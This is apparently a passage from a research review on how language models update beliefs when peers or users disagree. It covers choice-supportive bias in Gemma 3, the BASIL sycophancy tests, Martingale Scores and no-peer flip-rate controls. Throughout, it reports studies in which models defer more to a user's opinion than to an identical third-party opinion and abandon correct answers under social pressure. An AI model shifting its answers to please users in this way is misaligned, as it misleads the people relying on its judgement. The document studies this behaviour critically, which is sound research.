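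Three further experiments tested possible causes of the choice-supportive bias in Gemma 3 12B. To check whether the model was simply copying whatever answer it saw, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so its response still depended on the question. The bias persisted when the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes, which is evidence against the explanation that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training.

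In the third experiment, the prompt said the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. A second peer then gave advice as before. The flip rate was 33.2% with the first answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. In the main experiment, the corresponding rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. Whether seeing the first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it therefore depended on whose answer the prompt said it was.

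Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, but the control does not establish one. In the control, Gemma is also told that the first model's accuracy is unknown and invited to correct someone else's work, and either change could make it more likely to switch. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect with a user in place of a peer. Six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

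### Newer models and the weight of the first belief

The models in the latitude experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The suggested answers in their study came from tools and users, so the numbers may not carry over to peers. In a typical arithmetic problem, a calculator reports 137, and the model then has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127.

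Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial belief survives such a message. In their account, the odds on the model's own answer change as follows:

final odds = (initial odds)^w × effect of the message.

Bayes' rule requires w, the weight on the initial odds, to be 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave too little weight to their initial odds.

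Underweighting the prior can make a model overreact to disagreement and underreact to agreement, even if it judges the message itself correctly. Suppose the prior's weight w is 0.5 and the agent is 80% confident, which gives odds of 4. Its odds shrink to 2 before it considers the message. An opposing answer from a peer with 70% reliability then lowers the odds to 6/7, or 46% confidence, so the agent switches answers when it should have kept its own with 63% confidence. If the same peer agrees, the agent's confidence rises only to 82%, when it should rise to 90%.

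A loss of confidence in its own answer cannot fully explain Gemma 3's behaviour. If an agent's odds on its answer are above 1, raising them to any positive power leaves them above 1, so a peer that answers by coin toss would lower the agent's confidence but never make the other option more likely. Gemma 3 12B must also have treated the coin toss as evidence.

The source of a message affected both how much of their initial belief models kept and how often they adopted the suggested answer. The weight w was 0.30 to 0.85 when the suggestion came from a user, but only 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. Any party that can write to the conversation can claim that a calculator showed its answer, and all nine models adopted a suggestion more often when the user made this claim than when the user said "I believe the answer is" and gave the same number.

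Kawada and Kellis also worked out how reliable a source has to be before consulting it improves a model's accuracy. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, R its accuracy after a correct suggestion and W its accuracy after a wrong one. The source helps if its reliability is above

(G − W) / (R − W),

provided that correct suggestions help the model more than wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time alone, 95% after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one, the source must be right more than 53% of the time. On easier questions, where the figures might be 90%, 98% and 40%, it must be right more than 86% of the time. A source that is 80% reliable would help with the harder questions and do harm on the easier ones.

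An ideal observer never loses accuracy on average by consulting a source, because it can keep its own answer whenever the source is not good enough. The models did lose accuracy by consulting one. On one set of problems that they would have solved 76.3% of the time alone, a wrong suggestion close to the right answer reduced their accuracy to 22.4%. On problems that they almost never solved alone, a similar wrong suggestion raised it from 0.4% to 15.6%. So even when a peer's reliability is stated correctly, a designer also needs to know how the model handles the peer's mistakes to decide whether it should consult that peer.

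### Real peers and the model's own certainty

The latitude experiment used invented peers, whose mistakes were unrelated to which questions real models find hard. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired real models without telling them how accurate their peers were. Seven open-weight models labelled texts as positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions and judged whether remarks were sarcastic. When two models disagreed, one of them saw both models' answers and short explanations and chose again. The researchers repeated each round ten times and calculated an influence score from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete shift to the peer's answer). Most scores were above 0.5.

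Laustsen and colleagues defined a model's certainty as the share of texts to which it gave the same label all ten times. More certain models tended to be influenced more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across models and tasks. Gemma 3 27B was almost perfectly consistent on the sarcasm task, but its average influence score there was 0.89.

This correlation need not conflict with the latitude experiment, in which Gemma 3 12B flipped less often the more confident it was, because the correlation compares models with one another and the experiment compared questions within one model. Across the twelve models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, average ability on the tasks did not significantly predict how often a model went along with the majority. Within a model, however, conformity (there meaning any adoption of the majority's wrong answer) tended to be higher on harder tasks. A model can therefore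 flip less often on the questions where it is more confident and still flip more often overall than a less confident model.

Repeated answers are also a crude measure of confidence. In Gemma 3 12B, a calibrated confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 98%, so ten repeated answers would all match about five times in six. Laustsen and colleagues' measure would usually put such an answer in the same category as one the model was 99% sure of. Within individual models, they found an appreciable link between initial and final probabilities only in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though they might have found more with a finer measure.

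A model may answer consistently without knowing the answer. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 3 27B gave one particular label in every repetition for 92% of the texts, although the true labels were split about evenly between the two options. It was consistent because it favoured that label. A calibrated model would have had low confidence in many of those answers, so a large shift toward a peer may have been reasonable. The influence score cannot separate appropriate shifts from over-updating without the peers' reliability or the model's calibrated confidence.

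Laustsen and colleagues also repeated part of the sarcasm experiment with the receiving model's own answer and explanation removed. The influence score for Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76 when Llama 3.3 70B was the peer, while Llama's score stayed at 0.53 when Qwen was the peer. Qwen behaved much as Gemma 3 had in the latitude experiment, but Llama did not, so a visible first answer does not protect every model.

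A model can also learn a real peer's reliability from experience, so that it doesn't have to trust a number in a prompt. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 consulted six advisers, all real language models, and used feedback to update an estimate of each adviser's reliability. As the proportion of misleading information rose, the advisers' accuracy fell and so did the estimates. To compare the model with an ideal observer, a researcher then has to choose between the adviser's true accuracy and the model's estimate of it. If the comparison uses the true accuracy, a model that has misjudged its adviser looks as though it cannot update correctly.

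### Networks that exchange probabilities

Peers can also state a probability for each possible answer instead of giving a single answer. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues compared groups of agents with a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. The agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in networks of 12 and 23, had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private clue, such as a word describing the film's theme, and stated a probability for each film. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own.

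In the mathematical model, an agent first updates on its private clue by Bayes' rule and then pools its belief with its neighbours'. To pool, it raises each agent's probability for a film to the power of a weight, multiplies the results and rescales them so that the probabilities of all the films add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1, so pooling is a form of averaging. Two agents who both give a film 80% stay at 80%, whereas the multiplication rule of Easwaran and colleagues would take them to 94% on a two-option question.

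The agents' stated probabilities stayed close to the model's predictions in both networks, and the gap did not grow over the rounds. The agents also settled on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*. But this close fit does not show that they updated ideally, because the model averages beliefs. In the first round, the agents have separate clues, so averaging loses the synergy that multiplying would give. Averaging is easier to defend in later rounds, when the neighbours' beliefs overlap.

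Firsova and colleagues compared the agents with only this model, so another way of averaging might fit just as well. They also assumed that every agent weights all its neighbours equally, and their prompts did not say how reliable any neighbour was. The experiment therefore does not show whether these agents would give more weight to a well-informed neighbour than to a poorly informed one.

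## Consistency tests that need no answer key

Kumaran and colleagues needed an answer key to calibrate Gemma's confidence in the latitude experiment, and measuring a real peer's accuracy also requires one. Many questions that models discuss in groups have no answer key. A forecast for next year has no outcome yet, people disagree about whether an action is moral, and a verdict on a research paper is a matter of judgement. Researchers can still test whether a model's beliefs about such a question are consistent with one another.

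Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal and a 55% chance that it won't. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is a deal, and 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is none. It spends $1.15 and gets back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are safe from Dutch books if and only if a single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends tests based on this theorem because researchers can generate many logically related questions and check the model's answers against each other without knowing what will happen.

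A model's beliefs should also be consistent after it sees new evidence. If it has stated its prior and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, Bayes' rule determines what its posterior should be. An evaluator can therefore compute the ideal observer's posterior from the model's own answers.

### BASIL

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. The opinions in the prompts came from the user or from a person with a common first name. No other model took part, so the numbers may not apply to belief revision between models.

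The models judged how unfinished conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was socially acceptable. Each item had an outcome X, such as "the negotiation ends in a deal", and a piece of evidence E meant to make X more likely, such as "both speakers are willing to compromise". The model answered four questions separately:

1. How likely is X?
2. If X is true, how likely is E?
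3. If X is false, how likely is E?
4. If E happens, how likely is X?

The first three answers determine what the fourth should be:

P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))].

Suppose the model assigns a deal a prior probability of 40%. It also estimates that both speakers would be willing to compromise 60% of the time if a deal were coming and 20% of the time if not. Observing that willingness multiplies the odds of a deal by 3, from 2/3 to 2, so the model's probability should rise to 67%. If it rises to 75%, the model has over-updated by 8 percentage points relative to its own earlier estimates.

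Atwell and colleagues then asked the fourth question again with an opinion added. In one version, a named third party believed that X would happen because of E, and in the other, the user believed it. They measured the effect of the opinion as the change in the logarithm of the odds, where a shift of 0.69 means the odds doubled.

The table gives the average shift in the model's probability when a third party's opinion was added, and the further shift when the opinion was the user's instead. The last two columns show how the user's opinion changed the typical gap between the model's answer and the Bayesian posterior. They include only cases where the user's opinion raised the model's probability.

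| Model | Shift for a third party | Further shift for the user | Change in error where the model over-updated | Change in error where it under-updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | +9.7 points | −10.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | +3.2 points | −9.1 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 | +6.8 points | −16.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | +8.1 points | −35.5 points |
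| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | +21.3 points | −8.7 points |

GPT-4o-mini responded to an opinion mostly regardless of who held it. Llama 3.2 3B moved slightly away from a third party's view but strongly toward the user's. A test that used only the user's opinion would not have shown this difference, because the two models' totals would have been fairly similar, about 0.40 and 0.55.

The shifts are modest. A shift of 0.323 multiplies the odds by 1.38, the correct update under the odds rule for a peer that is right 58% of the time on a two-option question. Even Llama's 0.624 corresponds to a source that is right 65% of the time. Neither shift is plainly unreasonable by itself. It is harder to defend shifting more for the user than for the third party, since both gave the same opinion for the same reason and nothing in the prompt suggested that the user knew more.

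The signs in the last two columns follow largely from how Atwell and colleagues sorted the cases, so they show little about when social pressure does harm. If a model's probability is above the Bayesian posterior and an opinion raises it further, the error grows. If the probability is below the posterior, the same increase reduces the error unless it overshoots by a wide margin. Atwell and colleagues describe this improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

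In the example, one model said 75% when it should have said 67%. A second model with the same prior and likelihoods says 55%. A third party's opinion then raises both models' log odds by 0.29. The first model's answer rises to 80% and its error grows from 8 points to 13, while the second model's answer rises to 62% and its error falls from 12 points to 5.

### The missing term for the opinion

Both errors in this example assume that the right answer is still 67% after the opinion. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, and they included the third party partly for that reason. But their Bayesian posterior uses only E, so they compare the model's answer after hearing an opinion with what it should have believed before hearing one. As a result, a model that ignores a well-informed peer scores better than one that takes the peer's opinion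 into account.

Asking two more questions, with E already given, would fix this: how likely the peer would be to predict X if X were true, and how likely if X were false. The ratio of the two answers multiplies the odds, just as the ratio for E does.

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the third party predicting a deal if one is coming, and 35% if not. The opinion should then double the odds of a deal from 2 to 4, a probability of 80%. The first model's final answer was 80%, so it has no error, although BASIL would give it an error of 13 points. The second model's answer of 62% is 18 points too low, but under BASIL its error would be small.

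The first model still did not update well at each step. The evidence should have moved its odds to 2 but moved them to 3, and the opinion should have doubled the odds but raised them by only a third. The model overreacted to the evidence and underreacted to the opinion, and the two errors cancelled. To detect this, a researcher has to compare each shift with its own likelihood ratio as well as check the final answer.

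The extra questions should ask the model to suppose E because the peer may have relied on the same evidence. In BASIL's main prompts, the third party believes X "because" E happens. If the third party knows only E, its opinion adds little beyond a second judgement of the same evidence, and treating it as worthless may not be far wrong. Treating it as worthless is much worse if the third party could have read more of the conversation, and the prompts don't specify whether it could.

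Adding an opinion to the prompt also changes how the model learns of the evidence E. Without an opinion, the prompt presents E as known ("Suppose we know that the following happens"). With one, E appears only as somebody's reason for a belief. A careful agent might then doubt E more, which would lower its probability for X and hide part of the opinion's effect. This could explain why Llama 3.2 3B moved slightly away from the third party. It matters less when comparing the third party with the user, because both prompts present E in the same way.

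*BASIL* includes a second prompt format, in which the model predicts how often it would give an answer if asked ten times. In the conversation task, but not the other two, this format keeps E as a known fact and states the opinion separately. The models were much less consistent in this format. With no opinion present, their error averaged 43 points across the tasks, compared with 31 in the main format. Atwell and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other prompts.

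The method is rough, with an average error of 31 points before anyone has expressed an opinion. The test can show that four answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Some of the questions are also hard to answer sensibly. In the task on social acceptability, E is the country where an event takes place, so the model has to estimate how likely the event is to happen in, say, Egypt, given that people consider it acceptable. Extreme answers are another problem because, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, supporting information cannot raise a prior of 100%, so nobody can measure whether the information had any influence. About one in six of the Bayesian posteriors in *BASIL* was exactly 0% or 100%.

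The missing term matters more when researchers use the score for training. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give the same answer with an opinion as without one, using its most consistent answers as the target. This reduced the extra shift for the user from 1.163 to 0.120. A model that fully learned this would ignore all opinions, including those of reliable peers. The trained model did not learn to ignore opinions in general, since its shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.657.

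Two later studies take into account that an opinion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow false claims from third parties as well as from users, and that claims from apparently credible sources influence them far more often than the user's belief does. Some of what looks like deference to users may therefore be a general tendency to treat claims in the prompt as evidence.

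*Resist and Update* (2026) describes a benchmark close to the repair above, again with a user in place of a peer. A hidden state has two equally likely values, and the prompt gives the likelihood ratio of every signal. The exact posterior weights the user's testimony by the user's stated reliability, with no weight for a user who is right only at chance. The same disagreement appears in versions where the model should update and versions where it should not, so a model cannot score well by always yielding or always resisting. However, the benchmark requires a stated reliability, which is rarely available for moral questions and unresolved forecasts.

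### The Martingale Score

BASIL requires several probabilities for every item. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues needs only two, the model's belief before and after some reasoning. It tests the martingale property, an expected change in belief of zero. Across many questions, the researchers fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

The slope M is the score. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. If the slope is negative, the model tends to move away from its initial leaning, as it would if it overreacted to new information.

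The scores apply to single steps of reasoning, so even a slope of 0.1 can add up to a large drift. If the line crosses zero at 50%, a belief of 80% rises on average to 83% in one step, and a belief of 20% falls to 17%. Five such steps would take the 80% belief to 98%.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself that defended the opposite position. The table averages the scores over the six models and three system prompts, one of which told the model to question its opinion and another to defend it.

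| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. In the debates, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 scores for paper decisions were significantly positive. He et al. conclude from their pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The paper decisions are an exception, and it is unclear whether a turn in a debate is comparable to a paragraph of reasoning.

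The debates do not directly measure how one model responds to another. The copies had to defend assigned positions, and the beliefs came from a separate judge, usually GPT-4o, which read each step and stated how likely it found the answer. A positive score could therefore reflect how the judge responds to a one-sided argument. Other judges' ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.75 to 0.78 for models, 0.72 and 0.88 for two people), so the result is less likely to be peculiar to GPT-4o, but the judges could all tend to find one-sided arguments convincing.

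He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, which they measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, the fitted line gave a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0 and worse than 0.25 at 0.04. This is some evidence that the measure detects poor reasoning, at least in forecasting. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper decisions, where the official verdicts are unreliable.

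### Noise, calibration and zero slopes

Random error in the measured prior lowers the slope. Suppose a model's true belief stays at 60%, but each measurement is off by up to 10 points. If the second reading is 60%, the belief appears to fall by 10 points when the first reading was 70% and to rise by 10 when it was 50%. High readings are therefore followed by apparent falls and low readings by apparent rises.

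Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of the effect. For a rational agent, the expected slope is

−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the noise).

If true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.2, which is larger in magnitude than most of the scores He and colleagues found. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent with noise matched to their own data, and it scored −0.035. To remove the bias, they used the belief measured one step earlier to estimate the slope, since its noise is unrelated to the noise in either later reading. The simulated agent then scored 0.002.

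This correction needs at least three measurements, but the usual two-turn experiment provides only two. A researcher could get the third by measuring the initial belief twice, provided the errors in those two measurements are independent.

The bias cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it works in the opposite direction. But it could hide entrenchment in the forecasting debates, where the scores were close to zero. The bias may be fairly small there, since one judge rated all the steps together, and any error the judge repeated at every step would cancel out when the change was calculated.

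Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five models that chose chemistry and protein experiments and saw the results in batches. All the slopes were negative, which they interpret as overreaction to new data. This is compatible with the finding by He and colleagues, who studied models that mostly reasoned without new evidence. A model could become more confident in its first opinion while reasoning without new data, yet abandon that opinion too quickly when data arrive.

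Poor calibration can make the slope positive or negative. An underconfident model might give 70% to outcomes that happen 90% of the time, and 30% to outcomes that happen 10% of the time. Even if it weighs evidence correctly, most of what it sees will support the outcome it already favors. Its high probabilities will rise on average and its low ones will fall, which gives a positive slope without any entrenchment. An overconfident model would get a negative slope for the same reason.

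If an experiment shows a model only peers that disagree with it, even a rational model will have a negative slope, because it revises high priors down and low priors up.

A slope of zero does not prove that a model updates well. A model that never revises its beliefs scores zero. So does one that moves 20 points toward any peer's answer, if peers are as likely to answer yes as no at every level of the model's prior. This holds even if the model had been told that the peers' answers were random. Entrenchment on some questions can also cancel overreaction on others, which brings the slope to zero. Akke and colleagues note that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still do its task badly.

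### Correlating actual updates with Bayesian ones

A third approach compares each of the model's updates with the one that Bayes' rule implies. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, read the probabilities from a model's output. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured how much the sentence changed the model's log odds between the two names. Bayes' rule requires this change to equal the log likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the sentence's probability after each name.

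The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes. For the models in the main results, it ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and it generally rose with model size. The slopes were much lower than 1, at 0.30 to 0.48, so the models tended to update in the right direction but less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten these slopes, so the true shortfall may be smaller. All the models were pre-trained only, with no training to follow instructions, and had at most about 15 billion parameters.

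The difference between correlation and slope matters because a model that always moves half as far as it should still has a perfect correlation. So does a model that always adds the same extra shift toward its peers. Suppose three peer messages warrant shifts in log odds of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 toward the peer's answer, and the model shifts by 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The correlation and the slope are both exactly 1, but the model moves too far by 1 each time. The excess appears only in the intercept of the fitted line here, so a study of conformity that used this method would need to report the intercept too.

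*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the coefficient to follow beliefs over a long interaction. In one of its games, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent who follows one of two strategies. If the first strategy chooses action A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is using the first. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated them from the models' internal activity. The updates in the internal estimates were closer to Bayes' rule at first, but by round 10 their coefficient had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for these estimates also fell, from about 1 to well below it, so later moves changed its beliefs too little. The evidence here was an opponent's moves, but models in a long debate could likewise respond well to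 a peer's first message and too little to later ones.

### Coherent and wrong

Inconsistency is a useful warning sign that a model may be inaccurate. Andrews describes tests of logically related forecasts in which more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, and He and colleagues found a similar link for the Martingale Score. But a model with perfectly consistent beliefs can still be wrong about the world. Andrews notes that its choices follow from some well-defined beliefs and goals, but "both could be terrible".

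The repaired version of BASIL has this limit too. Suppose a model is 80% confident in B on a two-option question and believes that its peer is right 95% of the time. When the peer answers C, the model lowers its probability for B to 17% and switches. This revision follows from the model's own beliefs, so the model passes the test. But if the peer is right only 55% of the time and the model's initial confidence was calibrated, the probability of B should have fallen only to 77%. The model overestimated the peer's accuracy, and a researcher can detect this only by comparing the peer's answers with the correct ones.

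## How often models change their answers with no peer present

Models often change their answers even with no peer present, so a researcher can't assume that a peer caused a change. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B changed about 12% of its answers when it had no advice and could not see its first answer. Other models and prompts give much higher rates.

### The same question asked again in three ways

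Hao and colleagues built their experiment around a no-peer control. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of them. Second-round records exist for 1,040 of those, which gives 5,200 copy-question pairs.

Each copy then answered each of these questions again in three separate calls. All three prompts repeated the question, showed the copy its previous answer without the reasoning, and asked it to reconsider. The first prompt added nothing else, the second added the other four copies' answers, and the third added their answers and rationales.

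| What the prompt added | Pairs that flipped | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no-peer control) | 1,923 of 5,200 | 36.98% |
| Peers' bare answers | 2,436 of 5,200 | 46.85% |
| Peers' answers and rationales | 2,629 of 5,200 | 50.56% |

Peers' bare answers raised the flip rate by about 10 percentage points over the control, and rationales raised it by almost 4 more. Without the control in the first row, a study might have reported that bare answers changed 47% of the copies' answers. Of the 2,436 pairs that flipped after the copy saw bare answers, 1,342 also flipped in the control, though not always to the same answer.

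These percentages describe only questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagreed. If no copy would have changed its answer to any other question, the 1,923 flips with no peer present would be about 8% of all 24,500 first answers. More of the flips corrected a mistake than introduced one, so they were not all noise.

The experiment's other main figure is the 29.3% rate of "strict conformity" that Hao and colleagues report. It covers only the 3,277 pairs that kept their first answer in the control. When the copies saw bare answers, 960 of those pairs adopted one of them. The flip rates in the table are shares of all 5,200 pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the 29.3%. The same 960 pairs are 18.5% of the 5,200.

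### What moves the baseline

Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt three times for each of 198 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time, even though the model ran at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains that companies offering models over the internet don't guarantee identical replies at temperature 0, partly because servers process requests in batches and the make-up of a batch slightly affects the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab ran an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. After it removed the batch effect, all 1,000 texts were the same. A tiny numerical difference can change one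 early word in a model's reasoning, which may then lead to a different answer.

The wording of the second request also matters. On the same 198 questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider, with otherwise identical prompts. A request to reconsider may suggest that something is wrong with the first answer. With either wording, GPT-4o could see its earlier answer and changed it less often than when it started afresh (22.4%), much as Gemma 3 did in the latitude experiment.

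The choice of questions can matter even more. The flip rate was 39.2% in the main experiment's no-peer control on GPQA-Diamond, which also asked the copies to reconsider. That rate covers only the 105 questions on which the copies had disagreed, while the 16.7% rate covers all 198. If no answer had changed on the other 93 questions, the overall rate would have been about 21%, so the choice of questions explains most of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

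The no-peer flip rate also varies greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro, it was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 36.98% for GPT-4o and 74.07% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus. Each rate covers the questions on which that model's own copies disagreed, so the question sets differ. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 141 such questions and Qwen3-Plus had 337.

Neutral text in the prompt can raise the baseline. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six small open-weight models changed 10.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones when the prompt asked them to double-check, and 19.7% when it contained six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully." Each model's answer was the likeliest one according to its output probabilities, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. Both rates are far below the 66.5% measured when six lines asserted a wrong answer without naming a speaker.

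Repeatedly asking a model to reconsider can lower its accuracy. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to "Think again" nine times in a row. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. When they repeated the question without that instruction, its accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8%. Changes in accuracy understate how often answers change, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out.

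A no-peer control therefore has to match the peer condition in everything except the peer's message. Small mismatches can produce differences as large as the effect under study. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested models with objections from a user rather than a peer. When they moved the answer-format instruction from the objection to the original question and reworded it slightly, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave way 7.8 points less often. For comparison, the bare answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment had an effect of about 10 points.

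### Subtracting the baseline or discarding unstable answers

Researchers use a no-peer control in two ways. They can subtract its flip rate from the flip rate with peers, which gives 9.9 points for GPT-4o and bare answers. Or they can discard every pair that flipped in the control and look at the rest, which gives the 29.3%.

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model debate a question over several rounds. In a matched run, each copy receives the same messages for the same number of rounds, but with the other copies' responses removed. Batra and colleagues report every effect of debate as the difference between the two runs, so that they don't credit peers with the benefit of extra time to think.

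Subtraction also works for numerical estimates, which may drift when a model reconsiders them. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) compares turns that contain a peer's estimate with a turn in which the model is only asked to reconsider its own. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) uses a similar control in a simulated accounting firm, where the disagreement comes from a person such as a fellow senior associate. The control message expresses no disagreement and asks the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

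Discarding pairs that flip in the no-peer control can overstate conformity, because a pair that keeps its answer once may still be unstable. Suppose an experiment has 100 pairs. Half never flip, and the other half flip 60% of the time when asked again, regardless of what peers say. In the no-peer control, 30 pairs flip and the researcher discards them. Of the 70 that remain, 20 are unstable pairs that happened not to flip. When the researcher asks again with peers present, 12 of those 20 flip, which is 17% of the remaining pairs. If they switch to a peer's answer, the researcher will report 17% conformity even though the peers had no effect. Subtraction correctly gives an effect of zero, because 30 of the original 100 pairs flip in each condition.

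Counting only flips to a peer's answer does not solve this problem. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 88% of the flips after bare answers were to an answer a peer had given. But the peers were copies of the same model, and the questions were ones on which those copies disagreed, so the answers a copy might have switched to on its own were often ones its peers had already given.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable in the control, 1,094 flipped when the copy saw bare answers. Another 581 pairs flipped in the control but kept their answer when the copy saw its peers' answers. If the peers' answers never made a copy less likely to flip, about 581 or more of the stable pairs should flip on a second no-peer request. That is at least 18% of the stable pairs, and about half of the 1,094 flips. The assumption is doubtful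 because many copies had peers who agreed with them, which may have made them less likely to flip, so the true figure could be lower.

The two methods can differ widely, as they do for Qwen3-Plus. The last column of the table gives the share of the remaining pairs that adopted a peer's answer. The first row assumes that every flip in the worked example changes to a peer's answer.

| Case | Flip rate, no peers | Flip rate, bare peer answers | Result of subtracting | Result of discarding |
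|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, peers have no effect | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 36.98% | 46.85% | +9.9 points | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.07% | 47.83% | −26.2 points | about 39% |

With the no-peer rate of change subtracted, peers made Qwen3-Plus change its answer much less often. With its unstable answers discarded, peers influenced more than a third of the stable ones. Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Plus is very unstable when asked to reconsider and that its peers' answers limit how much it varies. Both effects could be real, because a peer can keep a model from changing its answer on one question and cause it to change on another, and subtraction gives only the net effect.

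Subtracting flip rates also misses cases where the peer changes which answer the model switches to. If a model would have switched from B to D by itself but switches from B to C after a peer says C, it flips in both conditions and the difference is zero. A researcher can avoid this by subtracting adoption rates instead, comparing how often the model ends at C with and without the peer's message.

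A simple way to test for the flaw in discarding is to run the no-peer control twice. The share of pairs that hold in the first run and flip in the second is the rate the method would report if peers had no influence. In the worked example, that share is 17%. Requiring five unchanged answers instead of one would reduce it to less than 1%, although answers that rarely flip would be harder to remove. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on a single control call and mention the opposite risk, that it may miss real adoptions. This can happen when a copy flips by chance in the control on a question where its peers would have influenced it.

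Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used a much stricter filter to study how models respond when a user suggests a new option. Before the user said anything, they collected 100 answers per question from each of six open-weight models and 50 from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They then separated out the questions on which all of a model's answers agreed. On these questions, models still switched to the user's suggestion 10% to 29% of the time, averaged across models within each of four question sets. On the remaining questions, they switched 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often.

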